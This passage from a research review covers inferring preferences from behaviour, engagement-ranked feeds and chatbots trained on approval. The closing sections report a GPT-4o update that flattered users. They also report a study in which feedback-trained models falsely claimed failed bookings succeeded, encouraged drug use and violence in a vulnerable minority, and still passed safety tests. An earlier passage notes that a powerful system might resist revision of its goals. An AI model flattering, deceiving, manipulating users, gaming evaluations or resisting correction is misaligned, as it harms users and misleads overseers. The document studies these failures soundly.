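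The absurd pairs are simple in the sense that their programs are about as short as those of any pair that fits Nadia's policy. Given a program for any pair that fits, including the real one, a few more lines that apply the planner to the goal will produce her policy. So no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for her policy. Each absurd pair consists of that shortest program plus a few lines, such as an instruction to pick the highest score.

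A believable account of Nadia is probably longer, because it also has to specify where she goes wrong and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay. In one experiment, the number was the last digits of people's social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include details like these for every bias. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational. If each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's starting probability, an account that is 20 bits longer than an absurd one starts out about a million times less likely.

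Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but call it a conjecture. Program length also depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the right account of Nadia is a single character, but they would have to know the right account first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the absurd pairs.

Even if the conjecture is false, we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the goal before using it, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then applying −p to −R gives the original policy, p(R). So if Nadia's behaviour fits the explanation that she wants sleep and often fails to get it, it also fits the explanation that she wants to avoid sleep and often fails to avoid it, which adds only two minus signs.

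The ambiguity is most dangerous when a system can change people's behaviour. An advertiser's algorithm might show people manipulative adverts, see them buy the product and conclude that they like it. The adverts may have given people a new goal, which they now pursue rationally, or they may have overridden a goal that hasn't changed. A system may act on the first explanation even if it assigns it a very low probability. Suppose leaving a person alone is worth 10, and a campaign would give her a craving that is easy to satisfy. The campaign is worth 500 if satisfying the craving is what she wants and 6 if it isn't. With a 1% chance that it is, the campaign is worth 0.01 × 500 + 0.99 × 6 = 10.94 on average, so the system runs it.

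### How far economists can get with choices

The economists Bernheim and Rangel have tried two ways of handling mistakes. The first, in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), was to build a theory of when mistakes happen. Unlike Becker and Murphy, they start from the premise that drug use by addicts is often a mistake. In their theory, experience with a drug makes a person sensitive to cues in the environment. A cue can then put him into a "hot" state, in which he takes the drug regardless of what he prefers. Addicts understand this and try to manage it, for instance by avoiding places where they used to take the drug.

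Bernheim and Rangel's model of addiction separates mistakes from preferences by specifying which state produces the mistakes. They supported this with evidence from psychology, neuroscience and clinical practice. One part of the brain learns which cues predict rewards, and they argue that repeated drug use makes it malfunction when those cues are present, which purchase records alone could not have shown.

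Their second approach, *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), needs no theory of the mind. It ranks option x above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances. Suppose Nadia can spend the night sleeping, reading a novel or scrolling through her feed. On some days she decides at breakfast, and on others at midnight.

| Options | Choice at breakfast | Choice at midnight |
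|---|---|---|
| Sleep, novel, feed | Sleep | Feed |
| Sleep, novel | Sleep | Novel |
| Sleep, feed | Sleep | Feed |
| Novel, feed | Novel | Feed |

The criterion can't rank these three options against each other. She chooses the feed over sleep at midnight and sleep over the feed at breakfast, so neither ranks above the other. Her choices conflict in the same way for the other two pairs. If she could also watch a shopping channel, and never did, the criterion would rank all three options above the shopping channel but still wouldn't rank them against each other.

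Bernheim and Rangel prove that the criterion's rankings are never circular, and that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice. They also show that when people's choices are only slightly inconsistent, it gives nearly the same answers as ordinary revealed preference. It works well for a shopper who is slightly swayed by where the jam sits on the shelf.

To rank Nadia's options, we have to discard some of her choices. Dropping the midnight column gives the order sleep, novel, feed, and dropping the breakfast column gives the reverse. People may see their interests more clearly at a distance, or they may appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel write, "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy."

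They consider several ways to resolve it using choices, and none works. Nadia could choose at breakfast which column a system should obey, but that would be another breakfast choice. A system could follow the more common choice, but anyone could change which one is more common by asking her again at lunch and at tea. The rarer choice may also be the better one, if she makes it when she understands her options best. A system could look for the consistent set of choices, but both of Nadia's columns are consistent.

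Bernheim and Rangel allow evidence other than choices to show that someone misunderstood the options. Suppose a man picks x when he hears two options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was too dark to read in, we should trust the first choice. A brain scan showing damage to his vision would justify the same conclusion. They define a mistake as a choice that was made in a suspect situation and conflicts with the person's choices in other situations. Americans in Britain who look left and step into traffic are making a mistake in this sense, because they don't step out when they notice where the cars are coming from.

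This definition may not cover Nadia, who already has the facts. To apply it to her, somebody would have to show that her brain misjudges the value of the next video in the way that Bernheim and Rangel think an addict's brain misjudges a drug. Even then, removing the error might not leave a consistent ranking, as Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue.

The criterion has a different weakness with the flies, which choose the road every time. Their choices never conflict, so it ranks the road above both ponds. If we declared all their choices suspect because polarised light misleads them, we would have none left to learn from. For people in a similar position, such as those with dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of otherwise similar people who are able to decide. Flies that aren't misled by polarised light might serve the same purpose, but there may not be any.

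### Assuming how people go wrong

Most researchers who infer goals from behaviour assume a particular planner, usually one that picks the best option except for random slips. Suppose Nadia scrolls through her feed instead of sleeping on nine nights out of ten. The formula that reward models use converts this to a gap of about 2.2 in favour of the feed. A designer who assumes that her choices depart from her goals only through random slips will take 2.2 as how much more she values the feed than sleep.

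Another designer might allow for a pull from the phone in her hand, which affects her choice without reflecting its value to her. That designer knows only that

value + pull = 2.2

Now suppose that at breakfast she chooses sleep for the coming night 73% of the time, which is a gap of −1. If the feed has no pull at breakfast, its value to her is −1 and its pull at midnight is 3.2. If instead nothing distorts her choice at midnight and guilt distorts her choice at breakfast by −3.2, the feed's value is 2.2. Both accounts fit all the data, but they imply opposite conclusions about whether she should have the feed at all.

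Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman developed methods for separating mistakes from preferences. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, these methods infer a person's preferences together with specific faults, such as planning only a short way ahead or giving too much weight to immediate rewards. The learner can separate the two because its designers specified the possible faults in advance, and it could not discover a fault they left out.

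Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, show what can happen when a fault is missing from the list. They simulated a driver crossing a grid. The driver gained points for reaching a goal and lost them for hitting cones or parked cars, and on ice the car slipped sideways 40% of the time. The driver tended to overlook ice, so it drove over patches it should have avoided. The researchers gave a standard learner the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, along with random errors and a different discount rate, but the learner still couldn't reproduce the driving. Its best attempt was more erratic than the original and sometimes missed the goal. It also largely avoided one of two ice patches that the driver had crossed about equally often.

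This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, who allow any planner. Banerjee's standard learner could use only planners that were close to optimal, and no goal it could construct made up for that restriction. So behaviour can show that a particular model of how people choose is wrong, but not that a model which fits is right.

Banerjee and colleagues then used a model in which the driver plans with only some of the objects in view. From the behaviour of 1,000 simulated drivers, they could infer quite well how prone the drivers were to overlook ice and cones. The estimates were worse for parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one is so large that drivers attend to them almost regardless of bias. In a more realistic simulator, about 12 minutes of driving was enough to estimate a driver's biases. But the researchers gave the model the drivers' preferences, and they have so far tested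 the method only on simulated drivers.

Other recent work has similar limits. *More Than Irrational* (2025) infers how poor memory distorts someone's choices, but it assumes a model of memory that is probably too simple for realistic agents. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several well-known methods treat a person's way of choosing as fixed, even though people learn as they go. Someone who orders oysters once and never again may have learned that she dislikes them, without any change in her tastes.

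Developers can also try to learn the planner from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues did this in 2019 by learning how people choose and what they want in separate steps, but ran into serious practical difficulties. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a system to infer goals directly from flawed behaviour. This training requires examples in which somebody already knows what the person wanted. That may be easy to know for a task like stacking blocks, but it is much harder for a teenager watching videos at midnight.

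### What a slightly wrong model costs

No model of human error will be exactly right, and a slightly wrong model can lead a learner to infer a goal that is far from the real one. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For example, the inferred goal can be very far off if the learner is slightly wrong about the discount factor, which is how much a person values a reward tomorrow compared with the same reward today.

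Suppose the learner believes that Nadia values a point tomorrow at 0.90 of a point today, and a goal gives her 1,000 points for picking up her phone but takes away 1,111 the next day. At 0.90, the reward and penalty cancel out, because 1,000 − 0.90 × 1,111 is almost exactly zero. The learner could add both to any goal without changing what it expects her to do, so her behaviour gives it no reason to leave them out. But if the true figure is 0.91, the pair is worth 1,000 − 0.91 × 1,111, or about −11, which is enough to reverse her ranking of any two evenings whose real values differ by less than 11.

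These are worst cases. A sensible learner would probably not add large rewards and penalties that cancel out. Skalse and Abate also note that another of their proofs relies on people who are almost indifferent to everything, and that such people are rare. They cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models of human error can lead to large errors in the inferred goal, but that more accurate models reduce them. Improving the model is worthwhile, although nobody can guarantee how much it will help.

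Some errors in modelling people's rationality are much less harmful than others. Many methods use a number, β, for how reliably a person picks the better option. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, in its setting, a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, so the order of the options stays the same. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested different values in small simulated worlds and found it better to underestimate people's rationality slightly than to overestimate it. This makes sense, because a method that overestimates rationality will treat some mistakes as preferences.

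But changing β can't correct a bias that always points the same way. If raters choose the longer answer whether or not it is better, a lower β makes the learner less confident about everything, but it still learns to prefer length. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) therefore lets the assumed rationality depend on which answers people are comparing. A developer could use this to give less weight to comparisons in which one answer is much longer, but only after deciding that length is a bias.

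*Inferring Transferable Rewards* also finds that if a person acts on a goal close to her real one, the learned goal will serve her about as well in new settings as her own choices would. This is reassuring for someone who chooses fairly well, but a system that learned from the flies' choices would help them find more roads. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), a learner with the wrong model of choice still produces a well-defined goal, which need not be the agent's own, so the system may give no sign that anything is wrong.

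### Changing the situation and looking inside

Watching people in varied situations removes some of the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate show that, under the usual assumptions, data from one environment cannot guarantee that a learned goal will carry over to every other. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares economists' methods with those of AI researchers, cites a proof that data from sufficiently different environments can make the goal carry over to new ones, even if the data don't identify it completely. But these methods start from an assumption about how people choose.

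Telling people something is often the most informative change. Sam stops eating wasabi after learning that it isn't avocado, which suggests that a false belief caused the first mouthful. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) explains that behaviour alone leaves both beliefs and goals uncertain, so a test that changes a belief can be very useful. It can't help with flies, because nobody can tell them anything, and it may not help with Nadia. We also have to assume that the informed choice is the one that counts, which is a safer assumption for Sam than for the patient who refuses surgery after watching films of operations.

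Another option is to look for evidence of what is going on in someone's mind. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan use the term "inversion problem" for working backwards from behaviour to the mental state that produced it. They argue that algorithms should try to do this, not just predict behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show what evidence about a person's reasoning could add. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Her move is the same in both cases, though her goals are opposite. If we could read Alice's thinking as a computer program, we would see whether she calls because she expects to win or because she expects to lose.

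That works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest, and a human brain has no labels. A scan might show activity that goes with craving or with pleasure, but someone first has to work out which is which, usually by relating the activity to what people do and say. We would then have to decide which of the two counts towards a person's good. Looking inside a fly's brain might even support the wrong answer, because the brain needs to detect polarised light but may contain nothing that represents surviving eggs. Someone who defined the fly's goal by what its brain represents would conclude that the fly wants polarised light and chooses well.

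### What assumptions can do

The remaining option is to state some assumptions openly. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions, because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and observation alone can't supply them. People make such assumptions all the time. We often agree about what other people want and when they are being foolish. We couldn't do this from behaviour alone, so we must share some of these assumptions.

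One assumption Gorman and Armstrong give as an example is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this isn't a good thing. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. They compare these assumptions to the labelled examples that guide a learning algorithm, and think nobody could write out a complete list by hand. Developers would have to try some, see what the system does and revise them. Gorman and Armstrong warn that a system that is already powerful might resist the revisions, because it would still be pursuing the goal it had inferred so far.

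A single assumption can separate many mistakes from preferences. If we assume that a fly's goal is to leave offspring, choosing the road is a mistake. People have other goals, so we need a different assumption for them. For Nadia, we might assume that the plans she makes in advance count for more than the choices she makes with her phone in her hand. The 60% in the example of Ana's groceries was also an assumption, and we could not have inferred it from her shopping alone.

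All learning from data needs assumptions. Science manages well enough with them partly because a false assumption often leads to a wrong prediction, which alerts the scientist to the error. But if a designer picks the wrong goal and planner, and the two together reproduce what people do, every prediction of behaviour will be correct and the designer won't discover the mistake that way.

Because behaviour alone cannot separate mistakes from preferences, a system with no prior view of how people go wrong cannot work out what they want, however many records of their behaviour it has. A developer who claims to have found users' true preferences in the data has therefore relied on some assumption, perhaps without noticing.

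Developers can still make useful inferences from behaviour by testing their assumptions on cases where nearly everyone agrees about the answer. If a model infers that Sam loves wasabi, or that American tourists in London want to be hit by buses, its designers can reject it without a complete theory of human error. A model that gets such cases right deserves more trust, though mostly for similar cases. False beliefs and lapses of attention are the easiest mistakes to agree on, so success with them is weaker evidence that a model can correctly interpret someone who knows all the facts and keeps scrolling.

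## What happens when feeds are optimised for engagement

An operator that ranks videos by Nadia's behaviour cannot tell her mistakes from her preferences, yet its ranking determines what she sees next. The ranking might only reflect an existing gap between her choices and her interests. Or it might widen that gap, by showing her videos she watches but does not value, or by changing what she wants.

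### A user in two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models how selection alone could widen the gap. It assumes a platform run to make its users happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading their behaviour rather than from greed.

Each user has an impulsive system and a deliberate one. The impulsive system reacts first to each item, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the deliberate system decides. The model has four main quantities:

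- p is the probability that an item triggers the impulsive system. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".
- q is the probability, after each item, that the deliberate system still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item to the deliberate system while it still wants more.
- W is what the time spent on one item would be worth elsewhere.

The deliberate system wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, further items are worth nothing to it, but the user keeps watching for as long as the impulsive system keeps responding, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average. The expected length of a session, T, and its expected net value to her, S, are therefore

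T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The deliberate system never opens the app if S would be negative. The example below uses made-up numbers, with v = 2 and W = 1 throughout.

| Nadia's feed | q | p | Videos watched (T) | Net value (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.923 | 0.5 | 14 | 12 |
| Harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
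| Much harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |

Two of the changes raise her viewing from 11 videos to 14, but one makes her better off by 3 and the other worse off by 3. An operator that sees only her session length cannot tell which has happened.

If p rises just above 0.91, the net value becomes negative and Nadia stops using the app. The app's operator would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to heavy users who suddenly announce they are deleting their accounts. They also prove that when an operator can change only p, sessions are longest when the user gains nothing from visiting.

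Content that is harder to put down may also be more enjoyable, so more pull is not always bad. Suppose that v is 2 + 0.4p. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, Nadia watches 11 videos instead of 10, and the net value rises from 10 to 11. At 0.8 she watches 14, but the net value drops to 9.2. Engagement is a good guide to value at first but later becomes misleading, as it did in Lehman's simulated grid. Kleinberg and colleagues compare content to food at a party, where a host does no harm by refilling the salad bowl but guests may wish he would take the crisps away.

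The model counts only the deliberate system's preferences as Nadia's real ones. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and her viewing could not confirm it. The model also leaves out habit, so past viewing never changes what she enjoys. Even without habit, the gap between what she watches and what she deliberately prefers widens, because the operator keeps finding content that she watches despite those preferences.

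### What Twitter's ranking amplified

In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's engagement-based ranking to find out what it selected and what users thought of the selection. They report the results in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each of 806 American users. The team also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed, as a comparison, because somebody who follows angry people will see angry tweets under any ranking. Participants then judged all of these tweets in random order.

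| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with most recent tweets (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's or another political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
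| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. The audit suggests that users got very little of what they said they wanted from this extra time. They slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but for political tweets, they preferred the latest posts to the ranked ones.

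The team then simulated a ranking by stated preference, choosing the ten tweets out of about twenty that each person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those chosen by engagement. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preference may therefore show people less from those they disagree with. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without this side effect.

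The simulation had few tweets to choose from, and about half of them had already been selected for engagement. With a larger pool, people might have found civil tweets from political opponents that they were willing to read. Kim and colleagues' study, in which participants arranged their own feeds, offers some support for this. Those feeds differed from an engagement-maximising feed even more than random feeds did, yet contained about as much material from the other political side. However, the study was small, and nearly a third of its participants were political independents.

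### Whether the gap was already there

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked for the source of the gap on X (formerly Twitter). In autumn 2024 they asked 715 American users about their values and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring. Posts from the accounts users followed tended to match the users' values, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those same posts, the ranking promoted values slightly opposed to the users' own, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication Republicans showed a slight match.

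Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well. Replies matched them less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values, probably because people also reply to argue. Replies made up under 7% of recorded engagement, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post she detests may therefore receive more posts like it and argue with those too. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this loop experimentally, and their records of individual engagement come from only 149 people. If they are right, the operator's choice of weight magnifies users' existing urge to argue.

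A feed's ranking may partly shape which accounts people follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to keep a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an index of political views by 0.12 in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who already used it.

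The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. This could explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one during the 2020 US election, found no effect on political attitudes. It also means a chronological feed doesn't fully reflect what people would have chosen by themselves, so the two audits may underestimate how much the ranking contributes.

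Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, party loyalty or hostility between parties, whichever way people switched. So the ranking on X appears to widen the gap between what people respond to and what they value, at least in politics, but nobody has shown that this makes their lives noticeably worse. Seven weeks may be too short to tell, and a general question about life satisfaction could easily miss a small loss such as the half-hour of sleep Nadia loses.

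### Steering people in a laboratory

A ranking can exploit a tendency its designers have never heard of, if that tendency shows up in the data. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, demonstrated something similar with three simple games. They trained a neural network to imitate how people played an ordinary version of each game, then trained a second program, the "adversary", to steer this simulated player towards a chosen result. Finally, they tested the adversary on real people, although it had been trained only against the simulated player.

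In one game, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 smileys to each square, but it could decide when. People picked its target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. The adversary gave the target square an early run of smileys and used up the other square's smileys when the player was unlikely to choose it, so most of those went unseen.

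In another game, 139 people had to press a key when they saw one shape and hold back when they saw a rarer one. The adversary raised the average number of errors in 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7 by reordering the shapes. It could not see how each person was playing, so it used the same approach for everyone.

The third game had ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could invest some of it with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to give back. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first to win people's trust, then cut its repayments sharply. It earned significantly more than an adversary that repaid at random. A second adversary, trained to make both sides' earnings equal, significantly narrowed the gap between them. CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where Dezfouli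 worked, emphasised in its announcement that the same method can be used to build trust.

These games are very different from daily life. Players had no reason to care which square they picked, apart from the smileys, while Nadia has friends, plans and other apps to consider. The stakes were also small, since everyone received 40 cents for taking part and players of the first and third games earned an extra cent for each smiley or unit of money. The adversary didn't exaggerate any cue, so it didn't create a supernormal stimulus. But a feed has advantages the adversary lacked, including years of data on each user and millions of items to choose from.

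The adversary also exploited responses specific to the kind of player it had trained on. When Dezfouli and colleagues set the adversary designed for people against a simple learning algorithm, it achieved only 55%. The cuckoo's call is similarly specific, since it works on the cuckoo's usual hosts but puts barn swallows off.

### Gaining by changing what people want

Nobody's preferences changed in those games. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain why training might reward AI systems for changing people's preferences.

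In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first one scores −100, but seeing it makes him like them, and each one after that scores +100. If the system scores each step by what Bob wants at that moment, ten steps of conspiracy theories score −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. Showing them is the best policy over any period longer than two steps, even though Bob would have objected at the start. The system doesn't need a goal of manipulating Bob to adopt this policy, because changing his tastes raises its score.

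Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement have this incentive. The simple feed described earlier does not, because its score adds up only the chances of a click and a reply now, with nothing for engagement later. It could still change Bob by accident. Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives, but Carroll and colleagues show that it can create others.

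Judging everything by Bob's original preferences also fails in some cases. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories and have no reason to let him grow out of them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining the goal when preferences can change. Each either permits influence that people would probably object to or is so cautious that the system should do nothing in many situations.

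The mathematics also can't distinguish bad influences from good ones. If we replace the conspiracy theories with something Bob will be glad to have discovered, every number can stay the same. Some changes of mind are clearly welcome. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

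Carroll's argument shows what training would reward, not what deployed feeds have learned to do. The experiment on X comes closest to evidence of the latter, since the algorithm changed whom people followed and what they thought. But the experiment doesn't show that these changes made users easier to engage, or that the ranking favoured the changes for that reason.

### Trying other rankings

If engagement ranking widens the gap, a different ranking should narrow it. The largest test so far, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to their normal Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. The alternatives variously promoted constructive posts, demoted toxic ones, added reliable news, or replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes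 or were likely to interest supporters of both parties.

Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points. The changes had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes.

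Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, so a platform that changed its own ranking might see larger effects. They also chose rankings they thought would be good for society, without asking users what they wanted. Their results suggest that a feed can become better for public life and a little less pleasant to read.

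Smaller studies have tried to give people the feeds they want on reflection. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that occasionally asks users, while they are watching, what they want to see more or less of. It then adds and removes videos, and sends YouTube simulated viewing signals to influence its recommendations. In a ten-day trial with 15 people, Compass users wanted to see 49% of the videos in their feeds, compared with 20% for people who had to adjust a similar tool on their own initiative. Compass users also spent 59% of their viewing time on videos they wanted, compared with 21% for the other group.

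The viewing times suggest that people will watch what they endorse if someone shows it to them. So part of the gap in Nadia's record may come from what her feed offers rather than from weakness of will. But the trial was tiny, and the repeated questions may have influenced what people said they wanted.

How designers ask users what they want also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed built from an interview about what they wanted, while 29% preferred the baseline feed. People who specified their own feeds through a structured form showed no clear preference, with 33% choosing their own version and 28% choosing the baseline.

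### Whether platforms gain from lasting satisfaction

Platforms can reply that users who regret the time they spend on a feed will eventually leave. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that social media companies earn most of their money by selling attention to advertisers. A user who has deleted the app provides no attention to sell, so the companies' long-term interest should favour feeds that people are glad to have used.

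There is some evidence that platforms can improve their feeds without losing engagement. The Twitter audit cites a workshop at which 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that using survey answers in a ranking can improve retention. It also cites an experiment by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues in which moving hostile posts down the feed on Twitter did not reduce how much people liked and shared posts. In Stray's experiment, the alternative rankings reduced use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes. X could apparently have had both a slightly less divisive feed and more engagement.

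However, an operator can keep users without satisfying them well. In the illustration, Nadia would still come back to the feed that was much harder to put down, even though it gave her a net value of only 1 and an otherwise identical feed with no pull would have given her 10. Only the risk of pushing her net value below zero restrains the operator. *Digital Addiction* suggests that many people stay on apps that they use more than they would like.

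That restraint also weakens when everyone else is on the app. Suppose Nadia's friends spend their evenings online, which halves the value of her time elsewhere and lowers W to 0.5. At a p of 0.95, where she would previously have quit, she now stays and watches 29 videos. Her net value is positive, at 5.5, but only because her alternatives have become worse. The students who would have paid to see TikTok disappear were in a similar position.

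Even an operator that wants lasting satisfaction has to detect it, which Netflix found hard to do from cancellations alone. Kleinberg and colleagues think even a small amount of other data could help an operator work out what kind of content it has. For example, it could ask a few users the next morning whether they were glad they had kept watching. The answers would help distinguish the two feeds that kept Nadia watching for 14 videos.

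## What happens when chatbots are trained on approval and use

A chatbot's developer can get users' opinions quickly, because users can give any answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down before they have acted on it. Suppose Nadia misses her sister's birthday dinner and asks a chatbot whether her sister is right to be angry. The chatbot could say that she is and that Nadia should ring and apologise, or it could say that Nadia was exhausted and has nothing to be sorry for. Nadia can tell at once which answer is nicer to read, but she may not find out which is better advice until she next sees her sister.

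Nadia's rating is likely to depend on cues such as agreement, warmth, confidence and length. Among people, these often accompany good advice. A confident doctor, for example, usually knows the subject. A language model can easily produce all four, whether or not its advice is good. The developer then uses Nadia's approval as another cue, treating it as a sign that the answer helped her.

### The GPT-4o update

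On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its updates with several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

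An example with made-up numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives the frank answer about Nadia's sister 8 points and the flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins 7.4 to 6.6, but lowering that weight to 60% makes the flattering answer win 7.2 to 6.8.

In OpenAI's checks before the release, the model did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on real users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but no release test measured it. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

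The A/B tests were unlikely to reveal the problem because they relied heavily on approval, which the new signal also rewarded. The expert testers judged the model's behaviour rather than its popularity, and their vague unease was a better indication of the problem than the test results.

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it was changing how it used feedback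 so that users' long-term satisfaction would count heavily.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a test that removed the thumbs signal while keeping the other changes. The episode is good evidence that users can like a sycophantic model in a short trial, but weaker evidence that their ratings made the model sycophantic.

### Training on thumbs in a simulation

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied training on user feedback without the other changes. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. They trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels based on the simulated users' reactions, then repeated the cycle with the updated model.

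In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In another setting, users talked to the model as if it were a therapist and approved when it supported their wish to take drugs, steal or become violent. The model began encouraging this behavior within a few rounds of training.

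Many real users would object to such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them and to treat everyone else properly.

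Training on approval favours this kind of targeting. If 98% of users approve of sound advice and the vulnerable 2% approve only of encouragement, a model that treats everyone the same can please at most 98% of them, while a model that can tell the two groups apart can please everyone. Targeting also makes the harm hard to find, because a random check of 50 users would miss the vulnerable group about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and sometimes scored better.

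Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, although it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

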